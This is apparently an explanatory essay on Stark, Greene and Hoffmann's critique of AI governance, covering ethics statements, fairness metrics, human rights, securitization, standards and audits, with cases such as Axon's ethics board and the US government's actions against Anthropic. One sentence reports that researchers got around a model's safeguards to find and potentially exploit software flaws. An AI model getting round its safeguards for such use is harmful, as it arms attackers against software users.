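# Stark, Greene and Hoffmann's critique of AI governance mechanisms

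## The chapter and the 2019 study behind it

AI governance covers the ways governments, companies and civil society groups try to steer how people build and use artificial intelligence. These governance mechanisms range from statistical tests of a model's fairness to national laws, and much of the writing on them asks how to make them work better. In *Critical Perspectives on Governance Mechanisms for AI/ML Systems*, Stark, Greene and Hoffmann (2020) ask whom the mechanisms have served. They argue that every kind proposed so far has in practice supported the corporate and state power under which AI develops. Reforms that rely on these mechanisms therefore risk failure or co-optation, in which the powerful adopt their critics' language and demands but leave the criticised arrangement in place.

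"AI/ML" in the title is the authors' label for artificial intelligence and machine learning systems taken together. They review six kinds of mechanism:

- technical tools that reduce bias in a model's outputs or make its decisions easier to explain
- values statements, the public documents in which organisations set out ethical principles for AI
- laws and government strategies, along with algorithmic impact assessments, in which an institution examines the likely effects of an automated system before using it
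- technical standards, the usually voluntary specifications that bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization write
- human rights frameworks
- securitization, the presentation of AI as a security threat, which moves it out of ordinary political debate

The chapter critically reviews mostly North American and European literature and policy, and contains no new data. It appeared online on 1 December 2020 in *The Cultural Life of Machine Learning* (2021), a nine-chapter collection that Jonathan Roberge and Michael Castelle edited for Palgrave Macmillan.

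None of the three authors approaches the subject as an engineer. Luke Stark has a doctorate in media, culture and communication. According to the University of Western Ontario, where he later became an assistant professor, he was a postdoctoral researcher in Microsoft's fairness and ethics group in Montreal. He was at Microsoft in 2019. Daniel Greene, who has a doctorate in American studies, worked at the University of Maryland's College of Information Studies, where his subjects included technology and labour. Anna Lauren Hoffmann worked at the University of Washington's Information School, and her subjects include the limits of ethics codes as a response to surveillance and data technologies.

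### How the authors read seven statements

The chapter's account of values statements rests on an earlier paper by Greene, Hoffmann and Stark. *Better, Nicer, Clearer, Fairer* (2019) examines what organisations take for granted when they publish principles for ethical AI. It uses frame analysis, a method that began in communications research, to look past the literal content of a message to what the writer emphasised and left out. The paper follows the sociological branch of frame analysis, which studies how a political issue comes to seem naturally attached to one set of problems and one set of solutions.

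Greene, the lead author, annotated the statements using inductive coding, which means deriving the categories from the text. For example, Greene coded a passage that stressed academic credentials as "expertise", later broadened that code to cover any decision that seemed to need expert knowledge, and split it into sub-codes such as "technical" and "legal". Hoffmann and Stark then compared the themes across the sample and noted where statements differed. Because of some of these differences, the team went back to the first round of coding to check that similar passages had similar codes.

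The sample runs from OpenAI's first statement in December 2015 to the Toronto Declaration in May 2018. Google published its AI principles just too late to be included.

| Source of the statement | Who stood behind it |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | At the time a nonprofit research company, with investors such as Elon Musk and Peter Thiel and corporate sponsors including Microsoft and Amazon |
| Partnership on AI | Amazon, Apple, DeepMind, Google, Facebook, IBM and Microsoft, with universities and civil rights groups as second-tier partners |
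| Fairness, Accountability and Transparency in Machine Learning (FATML) | A regular meeting of computer scientists, statisticians and ethicists |
| Center for Humane Technology | Former technology insiders who campaign against addictive design |
| Montreal Declaration | Academics and industry practitioners in Montreal |
| Toronto Declaration | Human rights nonprofits such as Amnesty International and Access Now, with the machine learning ethicist Solon Barocas |
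| Axon's AI Ethics Board | A police equipment company, which appointed police officials and AI researchers |

Microsoft, Stark's employer in 2019, belonged to or sponsored two of the seven.

### The seven themes

All seven organisations treat AI as everybody's concern and expect measurement to establish its harms. Greene and colleagues call this theme "universal concerns, objectively measured". The Montreal drafters write on behalf of "all human beings" and at one point "all sentient creatures". FATML asked researchers to tackle discrimination with "computationally rigorous methods".

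A much smaller group gets to judge, a theme the authors call "expert oversight". The Partnership on AI lists "Engagement of Experts" separately from "Engagement of Other Stakeholders" when describing its work. The experts are leaders in the sciences that build or study AI. The other stakeholders range from individual users to corporations that buy AI or lose business to it, so technical knowledge rather than wealth separates the two groups.

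Under "stakeholder-driven legitimacy", a project counts as ethical if it consults outsiders widely, even if no one has promised to act on the results. The Partnership, for instance, commits to listening to people in affected industries and bringing their concerns back into research. "Machine translation" is the idea that the systems themselves should be able to explain what they do. According to FATML's principles, developers should plan how they will explain an algorithm's decisions and consider using a model that people can interpret directly.

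The other three themes concern which questions an ethical discussion may raise. The authors use "values-driven determinism" to describe the paradoxical view that AI is coming whatever anyone does, yet humans are responsible for the values in it. The Partnership states that AI will "undoubtedly" disrupt the labour market. In its charter, OpenAI likewise assumes that systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work will arrive, and offers to help projects with the right values.

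If AI is inevitable, only its design remains open to question, hence "design as locus of ethical scrutiny". The Center for Humane Technology attacks the whole business model of capturing users' attention, but proposes mostly design changes, many of which Facebook and Google had already adopted. The Montreal drafters also ask about the concentration of wealth and power in a few AI companies, but the principle that follows is about developing AI that reduces discrimination.

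The last theme, "better building", is the assumption that the ethical course is always to build a system well. The Toronto Declaration comes closest to offering an alternative, stating that companies "should consider not deploying" a system where the risk to rights is too high or impossible to mitigate. The Partnership does pledge to oppose AI that would violate human rights or international conventions, which the authors count as its only red line.

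### Moral background

The authors call the seven themes together the "moral background" of ethical AI, a term from the sociologist Gabriel Abend's history of business ethics. Abend separates first-order moral claims, such as "a hiring program should not discriminate against women", from the assumptions underneath them. Those assumptions, the moral background, determine whether something counts as an ethical question, what kind of evidence would answer it, and whose answer carries weight. Two organisations can therefore share a moral background even if they disagree about every first-order claim.

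Greene and colleagues place the background of these statements closer to conventional business ethics than to social justice movements. Abend describes business ethics as a cycle in which a scandal breaks, a few people lose their jobs, ethicists found institutions and preach that good morals are good business, and markets carry on until the next scandal. Greene and colleagues see the same cycle in Facebook's repeated offences and apologies. They also find the same account of causes, in which bad ethics lead to bad designs and bad designs do harm, so the remedy is better designers. They consider it equally plausible that harm comes from large corporations that dominate politics without democratic control, in which case better designers would not help much. The statements also resemble professional codes, which spell out the individual practitioner's duties without questioning the business.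 In the 2020 chapter, Stark and colleagues add that a young and divided field has a motive to adopt high-minded, abstract principles, because they let it show a common front and mark who belongs to it.

The classification fits some of the seven better than others. The Partnership and Axon look like business ethics because businesses set them up. The Toronto Declaration fits badly, since human rights groups drafted it, appealed to binding law and singled out marginalised groups for protection. The authors acknowledge these differences but still include the Declaration, mainly because its drafters also assume that the systems will exist and the data will be collected. "Nearer to" is the team's informed judgement rather than a measurement, because they did not code any business ethics texts or justice movement platforms for comparison.

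Stark, Greene and Hoffmann end by worrying about what happens to critiques like their own. Researchers in "values in design", a field that studies how technologies embody human values, had argued for decades that software is not neutral. The new statements accept this, and FATML's principles even rule out "the algorithm did it" as an excuse, but they often leave out the social justice aims that many of those researchers had. Scholars used to being ignored, the three write, may now find that people have heard their critique and turned it into something they do not recognise. Their clearest example is face recognition. After researchers showed that such systems did worst on dark-skinned faces, Microsoft announced that it had improved accuracy across skin tones. The criticism had led to a more accurate product, but this did not address the concern about surveillance that the technologist Nabil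 Hassein had already raised when he asked who would benefit from machines that reliably identify Black people.

Greene and colleagues promised to compare ethical design with two political movements, the tech workers' campaign #TechWontBuildIt and the Movement for Black Lives. The 2020 chapter makes that comparison.

### What seven texts can support

Seven documents are enough to support a claim such as "no statement offers not building as an option", which any reader can check against them, but they are a thin basis for conclusions about ethical AI in general. The authors chose the statements for their prominence, give no rule for selection, and mixed a company charter with calls for papers and a press announcement. They describe the issuing bodies as independent institutions, which hardly fits a board Axon created for itself. All seven statements come from North America, and Stark and colleagues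 concede that English-language discussion tends to overlook principles in other languages. For comparison, Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues (2023) reviewed 200 sets of guidelines in *Worldwide AI ethics*.

The coding is interpretive, and the paper includes no measure of agreement between independent coders. A different team might well have found five themes, or nine. The authors also had no access to the meetings at which these bodies chose their members, and they acknowledge that their explanation for the absence of radical critics is speculation. The largest gap for the argument about power is that a study of founding documents contains no evidence of what the organisations did afterwards, though such evidence now exists for Axon.

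### Axon's ethics board

Axon, which was called Taser until 2017, is the dominant supplier of body cameras to American police. Its announcement of an AI ethics board in April 2018 illustrates several of the themes. The board would include roboticists, computer vision specialists, privacy researchers, criminologists and current and former police officers (expert oversight). Rick Smith, the chief executive, said its purpose was the responsible development of police AI (better building) and told the *Washington Post* that it would be naive to say police shouldn't have the technology (determinism). Public reports would demonstrate transparency (stakeholder-driven legitimacy). Smith also made clear that the board had no veto. In MuckRock's *Shifting from Tasers to AI, Axon wants to use terabytes of data*, Jeremy Gillula, a board member who worked at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital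 rights group, likewise described the role as advisory, with no direct effect on policy.

For a few years the board achieved more than its powers suggested. By the members' own account in the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), Axon kept face recognition out of its products, withdrew a tool for collecting data from social media and supported legislation on licence plate readers. The 2019 decision on face recognition is awkward for the study, because Greene and colleagues had found that the statements left out the option of not building, and Axon took that option on the advice of a board they had used as an example. They wrote in the 2020 chapter, a year after that decision, that little had changed since their study.

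In spring 2022 the board voted 8 to 4 against a narrow pilot of Taser-armed drones, which police would have used only where an officer might otherwise have fired a gun. On 2 June, days after the school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, Smith announced a far larger plan to station armed drones in schools and public places, with AI surveillance to activate them. The board had never considered that use. Its members had pleaded with Axon to hold back, and the company had broken its commitment to consult them. On 6 June nine of the twelve resigned. Axon paused the project the same day, as MPR News reported in *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* (2022), and Smith said the announcement was meant to start a conversation.

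The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023) describes what happened after the resignations. In September 2022 Axon announced a new advisory council headed by one of its own executive vice presidents. Axon's website carried no public reports from the council, and the old board's reports disappeared from the site. In July 2023 Axon bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian maker of drones and ground robots. Axon had not shipped a Taser drone, but it still described armed robotics as an opportunity. Ryan Calo, a law professor and one of the nine board members who resigned, told The Markup that ethics gives way too easily to commercial pressure and needs the backing of law.

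This history supports the point about the veto but complicates the rest. The members refused twice, which would be unexpected if the board's only function were to lend legitimacy. The first refusal held for six years. The second did not hold as a vote, but it succeeded for a time when members resigned publicly, a step they can take only once.

The first no longer holds either. In December 2025 police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon body cameras that check faces against a watch list of about 7,000 people, according to an Associated Press report in the Sentinel Colorado. Smith called the trial early-stage field research on a technology that had become much more accurate. Barry Friedman, who had chaired the old board, objected that Axon had published no evaluations and that no legislature had debated the matter. Alberta's privacy commissioner warned that the police had no approval for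 the trial. The police replied that they only had to submit an assessment and did not need to wait for permission. In April 2026 Biometric Update reported, in *Corsight revealed as facial recognition supplier for Canadian police bodycam trial*, that the police still had to give their oversight commission a report on the trial before going any further.

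## Fairness tools, ethics principles, human rights and security policy

### Technical fixes

Rick Smith cited improved accuracy in defence of the Edmonton trial. Stark and colleagues would class that improvement as a technical fix, a change to data, model or interface offered as the remedy for a social harm. Many of the fixes they review are methods for making a model fair, and computer scientists disagree about what fairness means.

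Under individual fairness, a system must treat similar people similarly, so somebody has to decide which similarities count. Under group fairness, some statistic must come out equal for different groups, such as women and men. One well-known group condition is equal opportunity, which the computer scientists Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nathan Srebro proposed in 2016:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = a) is equal for all groups a

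Here Y is the true answer, Ŷ is the system's prediction and A is the person's group. A lender meets the condition if, among applicants who would repay a loan, it approves the same share of each group. Stark and colleagues cite the 2016 paper as work on individual fairness, but the condition compares groups. Equal opportunity does not limit errors about people for whom the true answer is no. A stricter condition, equalised odds, also requires P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = a) to be equal for all groups.

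In a hypothetical city, police use cameras to match faces against a watch list. Groups A and B have the same number of residents, but the police put most of the cameras where group B lives. The system works worse on group B until the supplier retrains it.

| Each month | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People scanned who are not on the list | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| People scanned who are on the list | 20 | 100 |
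| False matches before retraining | 10 (0.1%) | 500 (1%) |
| False matches after retraining | 10 (0.1%) | 50 (0.1%) |
| Correct matches before retraining | 19 (95%) | 70 (70%) |
| Correct matches after retraining | 19 (95%) | 95 (95%) |

The retrained system meets both conditions and does a lot of good, giving group B 450 fewer false matches a month. Group B still gets five times as many false matches as group A because the police scan five times as many of its members. Retraining cannot change where the police put the cameras or whom they put on the list. The police also now recognise 25 more people from group B. Whether that is a benefit depends on why those people are on the list, which is the point of Hassein's objection to more accurate face recognition. The sociologist Alondra Nelson, whom Greene and colleagues quote alongside Hassein, warned against "confusing 'inclusion' in more 'diverse'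 surveillance systems with justice and equality".

Stark and colleagues accept that technical tools are necessary but object to relying on them alone. They find the same narrowness in transparency tools, whose designers often reduce accountability to a usable system or a clear interface. A person wrongly flagged by a system might learn exactly why and still have no way to contest the result.

Developers seem to have kept working on the same few problems. In *A Critical Analysis of Trustworthy AI Tools*, Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues (2026) analysed the 938 tools that the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, had catalogued by July 2025. Transparency was the most common aim, followed by fairness and robustness, while few tools dealt with security or environmental impact. The catalogue also included 24 certification schemes, which mostly check systems during testing and operation,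 and much less during planning and design, when an organisation could most easily decide against building something. The study counts entries under the OECD's own labels and has no evidence on who uses the tools or what they achieve.

Defenders of fairness tools could reply that the table above is itself a fairness analysis. Anyone who counts false matches per resident, instead of per scan, will find the disparity that remains and can take the figure to a city council. On this view, the tools are narrow only when people use them to ask narrow questions. This is a good answer to the complaint about narrowness, but it does not answer Hassein's objection, because a better measure of the errors does not help people who do not want the police to identify them at all.

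### Principles after 2019

Organisations kept publishing values statements after the 2019 study, and Stark and colleagues find the same themes in the new ones. The OECD's principles, which its members adopted in mid-2019, present "trustworthy AI" as a source of "inclusive growth". Stark and colleagues read them as a case for helping AI develop that doesn't consider curtailing it. In February 2020 the Vatican issued a call for AI that is transparent, inclusive, reliable, secure and impartial. Stark and colleagues see little connection between this list and Christian ethics, and because IBM and Microsoft co-signed the document, they suspect it was as much public relations as a serious attempt to deal with AI's effects.

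The signatures are weak evidence for that suspicion, since a company might sign because it agrees with the text or because the text requires nothing of it. The chapter does not examine what IBM and Microsoft did differently after signing, which would be the way to tell these motives apart.

A comparison with medicine lends support to Stark, Greene and Hoffmann's suggestion that principles also mark who belongs to the profession. Alpsancar (2023), in *What is AI Ethics?*, takes the comparison from the philosopher Brent Mittelstadt. Principles can work in medicine because doctors share a professional identity and a common aim, and because a strict regulatory framework protects patients. Software engineering is not a formal profession and has no settled norms of good practice. People who endorse AI principles can therefore claim professional standing without taking on obligations like a doctor's.

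There is little recent research on whether principles and responsible-AI teams change what companies do. Frimpong (2026), in *Ethics Suppression in AI Development*, compares Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft and concludes that competition can weaken ethical oversight even where the formal structures survive. Ethics teams may have only an advisory role, fast development leaves them little time, and so many departments share responsibility that nobody is clearly accountable. Frimpong distinguishes this from ethics washing, in which a company adopts ethical language mainly to look responsible; a company that always overrules its ethics staff may still have hired them sincerely.

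The evidence is limited, though. Frimpong worked alone, using company documents, public statements and reports of controversies. All four companies face intense competition, so the comparison cannot show that they would have behaved better without that competition.

Luke Munn, a media scholar, wrote a paper called "The uselessness of AI ethics". In an interview that Hendrix (2022) published as *Contemplating the "Uselessness" of AI Ethics*, he nonetheless called ethics principles a good starting point, though vague and unenforced. He said they become useful once a particular group agrees on what a word means in its own work. For engineers, "transparency" might mean that users can see how a system makes its decisions. Munn added that transparency must come with accountability.

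### Human rights

Unlike voluntary principles, much of human rights law already binds states by their own agreement. Stark and colleagues cite Mark Latonero, who argues that international human rights are a robust, global statement of the values that AI should not harm. They also cite Eileen Donahoe and Megan Metzger, who argue that human rights have support around the world and cover the duties of both governments and companies. For companies, Donahoe and Metzger rely on the 2011 UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which ask firms to apply human rights standards to their own products and operations.

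Daniel Munro, a more cautious supporter, identifies three pitfalls of relying on human rights. First, there is no adequate way to enforce rights against the private companies that make and sell AI. Second, rights are abstract, so people can disagree about what they require in a given case, as they can with an ethics code. Third, rights tend to set minimum standards, which a society can meet while remaining very unequal. For example, an employer could respect every worker's privacy and treat all applicants alike while keeping all the gains from automation for its shareholders. Stark and colleagues consider this third problem the most serious.

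Stark, Greene and Hoffmann also draw on the historian Samuel Moyn and the legal scholar Antony Anghie for a harsher criticism, that human rights suit neoliberal capitalism because they keep people alive without changing an economy that exploits them. Moyn also argues that rights often fail in practice because people lack reliable procedures for claiming them. Stark and colleagues add that advocates of "human rights by design" again concentrate on design, and that companies such as Salesforce, which sells business software, already base their AI policies on human rights.

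Stark, Greene and Hoffmann still see value in the human rights approach, and think that applying it "both carefully and radically" could improve AI and the human rights tradition. People in many countries and institutions understand the language of rights, and the debate about AI has revived interest in it at a time when rights are under attack.

States have since negotiated the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, a treaty that opened for signature in September 2024 and binds the states that ratify it. These states must provide remedies for people whose human rights are violated by AI systems, which partly answers Moyn's complaint about procedures. They must also assess whether to refuse some uses of AI through a moratorium or a ban, an option that hardly appeared in the statements in the 2019 study.

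Munro's worry about enforcement still applies. The convention covers public authorities and companies acting on their behalf, but governments may choose other measures for the rest of the private sector. It creates no court, and states need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests.

### Securitization

National security is also the field where Stark and colleagues most fear that a small group will keep control of AI policy. They take their account of securitization from Lene Hansen and Helen Nissenbaum, who identified three forms of it in a 2009 study of cybersecurity.

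Hyper-securitization is the tendency to exaggerate a threat and respond excessively. A likely example is talk of an AI "arms race" between the United States and China, which Stark and colleagues say threatens to make Cold War rivalry the model for AI governance. In everyday security practices, organisations tie a disaster scenario to ordinary experience to make the scenario more plausible. For instance, a security company might remind customers of scam calls in cloned voices to persuade them of the danger of an AI attack on the banks. Technification turns a political question into one for experts, whose judgements then pass as neutral. Stark and colleagues see this in the "expert oversight" of the values statements, and remark that the claim that experts are apolitical comes mainly from the experts themselves.

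Stark, Greene and Hoffmann conclude that the language of security lets both industry and governments set the terms of AI governance, but they concede that AI's military uses cause reasonable anxiety. Securitisation theory does little to distinguish reasonable anxiety from exaggeration, because it describes how people present a threat, and a dramatised threat may still be real.

Stark and colleagues tie securitization to "algorithmic colonialism", an idea they take from Rumman Chowdhury and Abeba Birhane. On this view, AI companies extract data from the global South much as colonial powers extracted resources and labour. The United States and China are chiefly responsible, with the help of local elites, and settler states do the same to Indigenous peoples within their own borders. Workers around the world clean and label data for little pay, while most of the money goes to the developers.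 Stark and colleagues say that securitization makes these inequalities worse, but the connection is loose, since companies could underpay data workers without any talk of threats.

### The US government against Anthropic

In 2026 the US government twice used national security powers against Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered the company to block all foreign nationals, inside the United States or abroad, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two models it had released days earlier. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented. Anthropic complied by switching both models off for everyone.

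ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) reports Anthropic's explanation that researchers at Amazon, its main cloud provider, had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that let them look for software flaws and potentially exploit them. Officials had been uneasy since earlier in the year, when Anthropic helped make its own product a security issue by warning that hackers could turn its Mythos model into a weapon.

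The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after reviewing the security concerns, according to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026). Fable 5 became widely available, but Mythos 5 returned only for US-based organisations that the government had approved. OpenAI had just limited the release of its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at the administration's request. The limits on Mythos 5 link security policy to global inequality more directly than the chapter does, although they excluded organisations outside the United States in rich and poor countries alike.

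The other action grew out of a contract. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the Pentagon told Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes what followed. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, replied that the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. He gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it did not, the Pentagon would declare it a supply-chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without restrictions.

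Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced its designation as a supply-chain risk. Croxton (2026) points out in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* that the government more often applies this label to companies it suspects of ties to hostile states.

Two courts then disagreed about parallel designations made under different statutes. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model and was still discussing work with Anthropic on Mythos. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon. The majority found enough evidence that Claude's restrictions and the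 unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

The appeals hearing in May does not fit technification neatly. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao called AI "a fundamental black box" and Judge Gregory Katsas said that the model was still unpredictable. On Hansen and Nissenbaum's account, technical experts would gain authority over a technology this hard to understand. Both judges instead suggested that the difficulty justified leaving the decision to Hegseth, a politician, over the objections of the company that built the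 model.

The two episodes are evidence against the chapter's claim that securitization serves industry and government alike. The government used it to overrule Anthropic, a leading company, which told the court that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions of dollars or even billions. Much of the industry took Anthropic's side. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists supporting briefs from four technology trade associations and from employees of OpenAI and Google in a personal capacity. One of those associations, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, later complained in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves contractors less certain of what counts as a risk.

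Anthropic's refusal is also evidence on whether a company's principles ever constrain it. The company gave up most of its restrictions under pressure, much as Frimpong would expect, but kept two of them despite serious consequences. Its disagreement with the Pentagon was still fairly narrow, because its policy already allowed the military to use Claude for offensive cyber operations and to analyze foreign intelligence.

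The chapter's claim that securitization reduces the number of people who have a say is better supported. Anthropic argued that existing law was not written for the surveillance that AI makes possible, which would normally be a reason to ask Congress for a new law. Instead, a company and a government department bargained over the limits in emails and draft contracts. The Commerce Department issued the June order in a letter.

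State and corporate power can therefore diverge even when few people outside either have any influence. If a defender of the chapter called a fight between the two another form of elite control, both cooperation and conflict would confirm the thesis, and nothing could count against it. The claim about who decides is safer because evidence could contradict it.

The courts are a partial exception to that claim. In April the appeals court refused to suspend the designation because it was reluctant to manage how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war. But Lin's ruling remained in force after the September decision. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit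 Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to hear it, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

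## Laws, impact assessments, standards and audits

### Strategies and bans

When Stark and colleagues were writing, most governments that had responded to AI had a strategy but no law. Canada announced the first funded strategy in March 2017. By the end of 2018, nine countries had funded strategies, and another twenty had written guidance or were working on it. Stark and colleagues find that these documents often echo the broad principles in corporate values statements.

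Cities moved faster, and several banned or suspended the use of face recognition by police and other public bodies. Stark and colleagues welcome these bans as a first step and say that social justice groups often prompted them. They also note that most of the bans do not apply to private companies or schools, and that many cover face recognition but not software that identifies people by their walk or claims to read their emotions.

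Officials in Somerville and Oakland cited the lack of technical standards for face recognition as a reason to ban it, according to Biometric Update's *IEEE takes on biometric standards for facial recognition to avoid social harms*. That reason no longer applies once such standards are written.

Some governments have since widened their bans, and others have loosened them. In September 2020 Portland, Oregon, extended its ban to private businesses that are open to the public. In 2021 Virginia stopped local police from using face recognition without the legislature's approval, then a year later allowed it for a list of purposes. New Orleans passed a ban in 2020 and relaxed it in 2022 so that police could use face recognition to investigate violent crime.

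Stark and colleagues report that critics complained the European Commission's 2020 white paper proposed to regulate face recognition without banning it. The EU's AI Act, which followed in 2024, bans a few uses of AI and sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems in areas such as education, work and the courts. According to the National Law Review, an amendment in July 2026 postponed the high-risk requirements to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. It also banned "nudification" apps, which make fake nude images of real people, from December 2026.

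The new ban shows that legislators will sometimes forbid a product outright, but it is weak evidence against the chapter's thesis. Few companies would defend such apps in public, whereas the postponed duties affect employers, public authorities and their suppliers. Another, more ordinary explanation for the delay is that companies were waiting for technical standards to clarify the duties, and the standards were late.

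### Impact assessments in New York

An algorithmic impact assessment is meant to identify harm before an institution starts using a system. The idea draws on similar procedures in environmental regulation, human rights law and privacy, and Stark and colleagues call it potentially promising. Their main example is New York City, which set up a task force in 2017 to study the automated systems its agencies used and recommend rules for them.

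The task force's report, released in late 2019, proposed that the city appoint an algorithms management and policy officer, but critics complained that it made few other specific suggestions. The AI Now Institute, a research group, published a shadow report calling for assessments at all levels of government, with periodic outside reviews of how well they worked. Stark and colleagues attribute the slow progress more to political pressure to keep the powerful benefiting from these systems than to technical difficulty, but they do not say who applied the pressure.

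The city created the post, but Tom DiNapoli, the New York State Comptroller, still found "incomplete and ad hoc approaches" to AI governance in a 2023 audit. His office checked again in 2026. City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) reports that the city had defined AI, published preliminary guidance on generative AI and begun a process for assessing risks. But some risk assessments were voluntary, and the city relied on agencies to report which tools they used. It had no complete inventory of those tools and no formal process for hearing public concerns.

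In 2025 the City Council passed laws requiring an Office of Algorithmic Accountability, which would evaluate the tools and take complaints. The office was due by June 2026. By late summer the city had budgeted for six positions and announced nothing further about the office's work.

More than six years after the task force reported, New York still could not list all the systems that an impact assessment would need to cover. Stark and colleagues were right to expect little, but this record does not establish their explanation, which is political pressure. Agencies have their own reasons to avoid extra work and scrutiny, and each new mayor has approached AI differently. The case for political pressure would be stronger with evidence that suppliers or police chiefs had lobbied against compulsory assessments.

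### Standards

Technical standards are more useful to companies because they help their products work together. Stark and colleagues see this usefulness as the problem, because a law can prevent a company from doing something, whereas a standard usually coordinates companies that already plan to do it and so supports the industry's growth.

Stark, Greene and Hoffmann point to SC 42, the AI committee shared by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which began with drafts on terminology and on a framework for machine learning systems. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology published a plan in August 2019 that focused on benchmarks, tools and metrics, with little on wider social effects. The IEEE, a professional association for engineers, was developing an ethics certification for AI,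 but organisations had to buy corporate membership of its standards association to take part.

One IEEE project, P7013, was a more ambitious proposed standard for automated facial analysis. Its working group planned to define how developers should measure the diversity of their face data and to create a rating system for contexts in which nobody should use the technology. The standard would have included the option of not building a system for a particular context, which Greene and colleagues had found missing from most values statements.

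Stark and colleagues describe the group as still at work, but it had ended about a year before their chapter appeared. According to minutes published by IEEE (2019), the responsible committee discussed the group's leadership and prospects of progress on 19 December 2019, then voted without objection to dissolve it. The committee wanted work on facial analysis to continue. It decided to build connections with industry and to review whether to withdraw or reword the project's authorisation. StandICT.eu's catalogue entry, *P7013*, still lists the standard as under development and gives no publication date.

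A different IEEE committee did finish a standard for face recognition, which specifies a technical architecture and functional, performance and security requirements (IEEE, 2023). Engineers agreed on how to build face recognition, but the project on where not to use it lost its working group. That outcome fits the chapter's argument better than any example in it. However, there is no mention of industry pressure in the minutes, and a volunteer group can also collapse because its leaders fall out or its task is too hard.

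### Who writes the EU's standards

Standards matter more in the EU because they can have legal force. The AI Act sets requirements for high-risk systems, such as proper risk management and data governance, but leaves much of the detail to standards bodies. If a company follows a "harmonised standard" approved by the Commission, the law presumes it has complied. Most companies can assess their own compliance, which Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, calls a win for industry.

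A committee called JTC 21 is writing the standards for two private bodies, CEN and CENELEC. It does not publish a list of its members. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) used mainly LinkedIn searches to identify 143 people who seemed to be involved.

| Affiliation | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
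| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Other | 29 | 20% |

Corporations and consultancies together made up 55%. The list is incomplete, since the Commission put the number of experts at more than 200, and the researchers could not confirm every person's membership.

In early 2025 the European Commission accepted that industry had the majority of the experts. A year later, replying to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, the Commission cited a questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half. The two counts may differ mainly in how they treat consultants. If the 24 consultants in the table count as independents, 62% of that sample comes from outside the corporations. Whether it is reasonable to count them that way depends on who pays them, which they do not have to disclose publicly.

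A large company can also have more influence than a head count suggests. National standards bodies vote on the drafts, and a multinational can join the body in every country where it has an office. An anonymous expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that people from seven countries had made very similar points and all had "the same line manager". Microsoft staff regularly led at least three national delegations. The trade union, consumer, environmental and small-business organisations that receive EU funding to take part cannot vote, although the small-business organisation chairs the working group for the risk and quality management standards.

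The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 is better evidence of who has power. SC 42, chaired by a Huawei vice president, had produced this standard for managing AI within an organisation, and a Microsoft employee had edited it. An expert on both committees said that large technology companies pushed hard for the EU to adopt it. The European Commission nevertheless ruled it unsuitable, because "risk" in the ISO standard means risk to the organisation, while the AI Act covers risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights.

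The companies may still have gained from the dispute, which delayed work on quality management by more than a year. Some of Corporate Europe Observatory's interviewees suspected that the delay was deliberate. By February 2026 the Commission had not approved any harmonised standard for the AI Act.

Corporate Europe Observatory had complained to the European Ombudsman that the Commission let private bodies write these rules in secret. On 25 November the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, found no maladministration (*How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). Anjinho concluded that the Commission holds the standards bodies accountable, reviews the substance of their standards before approval and is working to involve civil society more. Anjinho also urged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more transparency. The decision is about the Commission's conduct,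 so it does not settle how much influence large companies have inside the committee.

### New York's bias audits

Stark and colleagues barely discuss audits, so New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, is a way to test their critique on a case they did not choose. The law requires employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify applicants.

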